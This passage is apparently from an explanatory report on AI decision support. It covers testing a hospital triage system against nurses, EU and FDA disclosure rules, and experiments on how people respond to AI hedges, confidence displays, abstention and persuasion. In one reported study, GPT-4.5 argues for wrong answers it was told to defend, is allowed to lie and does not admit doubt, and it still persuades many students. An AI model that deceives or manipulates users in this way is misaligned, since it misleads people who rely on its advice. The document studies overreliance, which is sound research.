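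|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test hospitals | 4% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| This emergency department | 7% | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| This hospital's phone line | 18% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

False alarms are the share of non-urgent patients rated urgent. They matter because a system that called everyone urgent would never miss anybody.

The hospital should use the system in the emergency department. The system misses about 7 percent of urgent patients there, while the nurses miss 13 percent, so following it would catch 60 more of every 1,000. A manager who required it to match the 4 percent miss rate the developer reported would reject it.

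The courtroom test needs changing here. A judge can exclude unreliable evidence, but a hospital that rejects a system still has to sort its patients, so it has to compare the system with whatever would replace it.

The phone line is an example of what the committee calls function creep. The developer built the system for patients whose vital signs a nurse has just measured, and callers usually can't supply theirs. The system does worse than nurses on both counts when used on the phone line. If the hospital had approved "the triage system" in general, a manager might have extended it to the phone line without anyone testing it there. The approval should name the patients, the setting and the decision it covers, and a new use should require a new test.

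The number of test patients matters too. If the hospital had checked only 100 urgent cases and the system had missed seven, the system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent. That range includes the nurses' rate, so the hospital couldn't be confident that the system was better.

The committee's note adds some checks that belong in the purchase contract. The hospital should be able to let independent evaluators test the system, and the developer should disclose enough about how it works for them to look for likely weaknesses. The hospital's log of past advice should also include the information the system received and any settings that affect the result. The expert in *Weber* kept no such record, and a hospital without one couldn't properly investigate a patient's death.

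### What regulators require developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Developers of such systems must give buyers instructions that state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how they measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of patients. Hospitals must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An organization that turns a general chatbot into a triage adviser takes on the developer's duties, which strongly discourages extending systems beyond their original purpose.

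These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as triage.

The American approach relies more on recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it advised developers to tell users what the AI does, what information it needs, how well it performed in tests, including for different groups of patients, and what its known limits are. It suggested putting this in a short summary called a model card. The guidance doesn't bind developers, although a company that ignores it may have more trouble getting its device cleared. American law also exempts some software that advises doctors and nurses. One condition is that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves,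 which a triage nurse with 20 people waiting can hardly do.

Both sets of disclosures would help a hospital decide whether a system is worth testing, but they come from the developer and mostly describe other hospitals' patients. A label listing a 96 percent catch rate for urgent cases would be accurate for the developer's test hospitals in the table but wrong for this emergency department. It would also omit the nurses' own rate, which only the hospital can measure.

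## How people respond when an AI system hedges

A hospital that has measured its triage system's error rate still doesn't know how its nurses will use the advice. They might overrule the system when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Researchers study this by giving people advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and varying how much doubt the system expresses.

### Lower trust and better reliance

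There are two ways to respond well to advice and two ways to respond badly:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A hedge can lower trust without improving anything. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. These figures are invented:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good responses |
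|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Hedge on every answer | 56 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 70 | 8 | 12 | 82 |

Hedging every answer leads people to reject four more wrong answers, but also 16 more right ones. An experimenter who measured only trust, or how often people accepted advice, would see a drop in both hedged rows and couldn't tell which kind of hedging had helped.

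*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on medical questions, alone and with a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician failed to switch to the right answer 36 percent of the time, and when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer 35 percent of the time.

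The physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, when they judged that a cited source supported it. They adopted right advice 77 percent of the time when they saw such support and 34 percent of the time when they did not. They resisted wrong advice 35 percent of the time when they saw support and 92 percent of the time when they did not. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. However, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system gave sources.

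### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedging. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

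| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half beginning "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half beginning "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge clearly improved accuracy, while the impersonal one produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Hedges were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones, so they didn't help people spot the wrong ones. They seem to have improved accuracy by prompting people to check other sources. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones.

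This is good evidence that a hedge can reduce overreliance, but the system was right only half the time and people did better without it, so almost anything that made them rely on it less would have helped. If the system had been right 95 percent of the time, the same hedges might have caused more wrong answers than they prevented. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

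In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of its ordinary answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

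### Numbers, diagrams and colored words

More detailed displays of uncertainty have worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs the same kind of task, with eight medical questions and a model that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

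None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the four groups. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 67 percent for those who saw no uncertainty information. The diagram led people to check less. They opened the model's links on 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent, and searched the web on 25 percent instead of 34 percent. Perhaps people took the diagram of the reasoning as a sign that someone had already checked it.

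Oddly, randomly placed hedges improved accuracy in one experiment, while the model's own uncertainty scores did not in the other. This may be because "I'm not sure" is blunter than a colored bar, or because the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model that may have given low uncertainty scores to many of its wrong answers. The experiment with scores also had only 48 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

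Ordinary users don't agree on what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular chatbot users. Some took "85% confident" to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant took high confidence to mean the system had already checked its work, so there was no need to check it again. Some changed their interpretation partway through the interview.

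Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Among people who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. Both effects were small, but high confidence raised ratings about as much as being correct did, even though confidence was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. Participants were only rating a screenshot, though, and might have read more carefully before taking a drug.

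People may also have no better answer of their own when an AI system hedges. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that a confidence score for each prediction helped people trust the right predictions, but suggested that their decisions might improve only if they knew something the AI system didn't. For example, someone who knows nothing about a drug interaction and learns that a system is 55 percent sure about it still needs to ask someone who knows, such as a pharmacist.

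### Hedging only the doubtful answers

A hedge that appears mainly on wrong answers can work very well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks one from 24 similar pieces. The person usually can't see which piece it took. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves and asked whether they would accept each one or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation.

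| What the system told the person | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

When people saw only the original message, they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of what the system had done, with no expression of doubt, helped a great deal. Hedging on the wrong moves helped even more, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

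The last row shows the realistic case, in which GPT-4.1's own uncertainty determined where to hedge. On these moves, it identified errors no better than chance. People accepted far fewer right moves than with the description alone, and only slightly fewer wrong ones. Only 36 percent of the moves were right, so rejecting them was often correct. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90 percent of the time, they would respond correctly to 75 percent of its moves with descriptions alone and to 59 percent with the badly placed hedges.

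People in the experiment responded sensibly to well-placed hedges, so the main obstacle was the model's poor ability to detect its own mistakes. The result may not carry over to medicine, because placing bricks in a puzzle is a very different task and models' assessments of their own answers are more accurate on some tasks than on others.

### A witness caught in a mistake

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors read about witnesses who differed in how sure they sounded about a detail. At first, jurors found the more confident witness more credible. After they learned that the detail was wrong, the witness who had been sure of it lost more credibility than the one who had hedged, and the hedging witness could end up the more credible of the two.

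In a 2008 paper, Tenney and two coauthors had participants choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants favored the witness whose confidence had matched what the witness knew, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. To explain this, Tenney proposes that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge until they learn otherwise. A witness who says "I'm certain about the car, but less sure about the time" loses a little credibility at first, but keeps more than a witness who was certain of both if the time turns out to be wrong.

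In later experiments, published in 2019, Tenney and others found an exception. Advisers who had put their overconfidence into words lost standing once people learned how they had performed. Those who had shown it only through their manner kept their advantage, apparently because they had made no claim to hold against them. A chatbot's fluent, detailed prose may protect it in the same way. If it gives the wrong dose in a polished paragraph but never says "I'm certain," the user has no explicit claim of certainty to hold against it.

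Warren and colleagues found a partial parallel for AI. After giving their first ratings, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale, with larger drops when the chatbot had expressed high confidence. But trust in confident answers started higher, so the larger drops don't establish that a hedging chatbot ended up more trusted, as Tenney's witness could be. Once participants knew the truth, the type of indicator, such as a label or a percentage, no longer significantly affected trust.

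### An assistant that is always wrong

Hedging protects credibility only if the listener discovers the mistake. People who use AI have no opposing lawyer to expose mistakes, so they usually have to find them themselves, which they are not good at.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Some students got an assistant that was right in the first four conversations, and others got one that was wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often it won them over in that last conversation:

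| Student's view of the last question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not follow an assistant significantly less often when it was always wrong. Those in the first no-feedback experiment were somewhat suspicious, since they rated the wrong assistant as making more mistakes, but they followed it anyway. Students who received feedback learned quickly, but even after four exposed errors, the assistant still persuaded 61 percent of those who were unsure.

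The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an honest assistant that makes a mistake. The students also had nothing at stake. But the test was easier than real life in another respect, because an assistant that is wrong every time should be much easier to detect than one that is wrong once in 20 answers.

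Some uses of AI give quick feedback, as when code won't run, but medical, legal and financial advice often doesn't. A couple who follow bad advice on wording a will may both die without learning of the mistake. An investor who loses money can't easily tell bad advice from bad luck.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7 percent of them. Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly associated with asking for support rather than disputing the answer. About 32 percent of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent included a written web address. The records include only the user's next message, so they don't show whether users checked elsewhere, and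 users who disputed an answer may themselves have been wrong.

### When the adviser argues better than people do

AI systems are also very good at defending their answers. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In the last of Jones's experiments, students followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

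Jones and colleagues found that wrong answers were harder to defend than right ones only when people already had a firm opinion. In the first conversation, on questions where students were very confident, the assistant changed their minds 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. When students were unsure, being right gave it no advantage. People mostly seek advice when they are unsure, which is when an argument's strength is least useful for judging whether to believe it.

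An unhedged error is more dangerous from an articulate AI system than from a less articulate adviser. A user who asks a skeptical question gets a good reply and comes away more convinced of something false. The same skill is useful when the system is right, since it could persuade some of the physicians who rejected good corrections. It matters whether the system argues more firmly for answers that are more likely to be true. If it defends a 55 percent guess as well as a 99 percent conclusion, the listener can't use the strength of the argument to judge how likely the answer is to be right.

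Advice that sounds convincing doesn't always change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Yet donation decisions didn't differ across the three groups. Hackenburg's systems did raise money, perhaps because they were meant to, whereas Maier's chatbots were meant to discuss the decision.

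### How AI users differ from jurors

Mock jurors and AI users both tend to overlook mild hedges. Jurors treated "consistent with" as an identification, and an impersonal "It's not clear, but..." did little to stop people from following a medical search engine. Both groups respond to blunter wording. "Cannot be excluded" lowered convictions. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's," and 96 percent with "I am certain it's." But blunt wording influences people whether or not the advice is right, so it helps only if it matches how reliable the advice is.

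AI users should have an advantage over jurors, who normally hear an expert only once, because repeated use could teach them where a system goes wrong. Jones's students started to learn this within four conversations, but only when someone told them the answers. Without that feedback, even a year of daily use may make people familiar with a system without teaching them where it goes wrong.

Being able to ask an AI system follow-up questions can make people more likely to accept its errors, even though they could use the conversation to expose them. When students in Jones's study were confident in a correct answer, an assistant that could discuss the question persuaded 42 percent of them to abandon it, compared with 17 percent for one that only displayed the wrong answer. The assistant that discussed the question was instructed not to admit doubt, whereas an honest system might do so when questioned.

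### Showing a track record

If users can't discover errors on their own, a developer could show them the system's record. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested something close to this by telling people how well an AI system's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Among those using an overconfident system, 74 percent recognized that it was overconfident, far more than among people who weren't told. Those who were told also trusted its predictions less, but they didn't make better decisions, because many now relied on the system too little.

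That result is a reason to use the system's calibration record to correct the confidence figure before showing it. Users who are told only that the system's confidence figures are too high have to guess by how much, and they may discount its best answers along with its worst.

Practice cases could give users the feedback that real cases lack. Before a doctor starts using a diagnostic system, the hospital might have them work through 20 solved cases with the system's advice, showing the correct diagnosis after each. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, though, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 randomly chosen cases will contain no errors. The doctor would then learn to trust the system without learning when to be careful. The hospital could deliberately include six cases the system got wrong, and explain that such errors are much rarer in practice so that the doctor doesn't underrate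 it.

### Declining to answer

A system can also say nothing when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For some participants, the system displayed "No advice available" on two of the early decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to its recommendation on the last two:

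| Self-rated financial skill | System always advised | System sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

People who considered themselves skilled became more receptive to a system that sometimes gave no advice. Receptiveness fell slightly among the others, but that could be due to chance. The confident group also reported less mental effort, which fits the idea that confident people tire of weighing advice they didn't ask for. This could matter for doctors, who sometimes ignore good recommendations because they get too many.

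Part of the improvement may have come from the experiment's design. On the two decisions where the system declined to advise one group, it recommended another, equally good option to the other group, which could have irritated people who had already chosen well. The experiment also can't show whether declining leads to more appropriate reliance, because all the advice was right. Declining may make people more receptive to bad advice as well as good.

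The system declined at random, although participants had read that it gave advice when it rated that advice as useful. A real system would be meant to decline when it was likely to be wrong, but declining can be a mistake even then. Suppose it is right 60 percent of the time on its hardest tax questions, while a user working alone is right 40 percent of the time. If the user would have followed the advice, declining means 20 fewer right answers in every 100 such questions. To decide when to decline, the system needs an estimate of how well the user would do without it.
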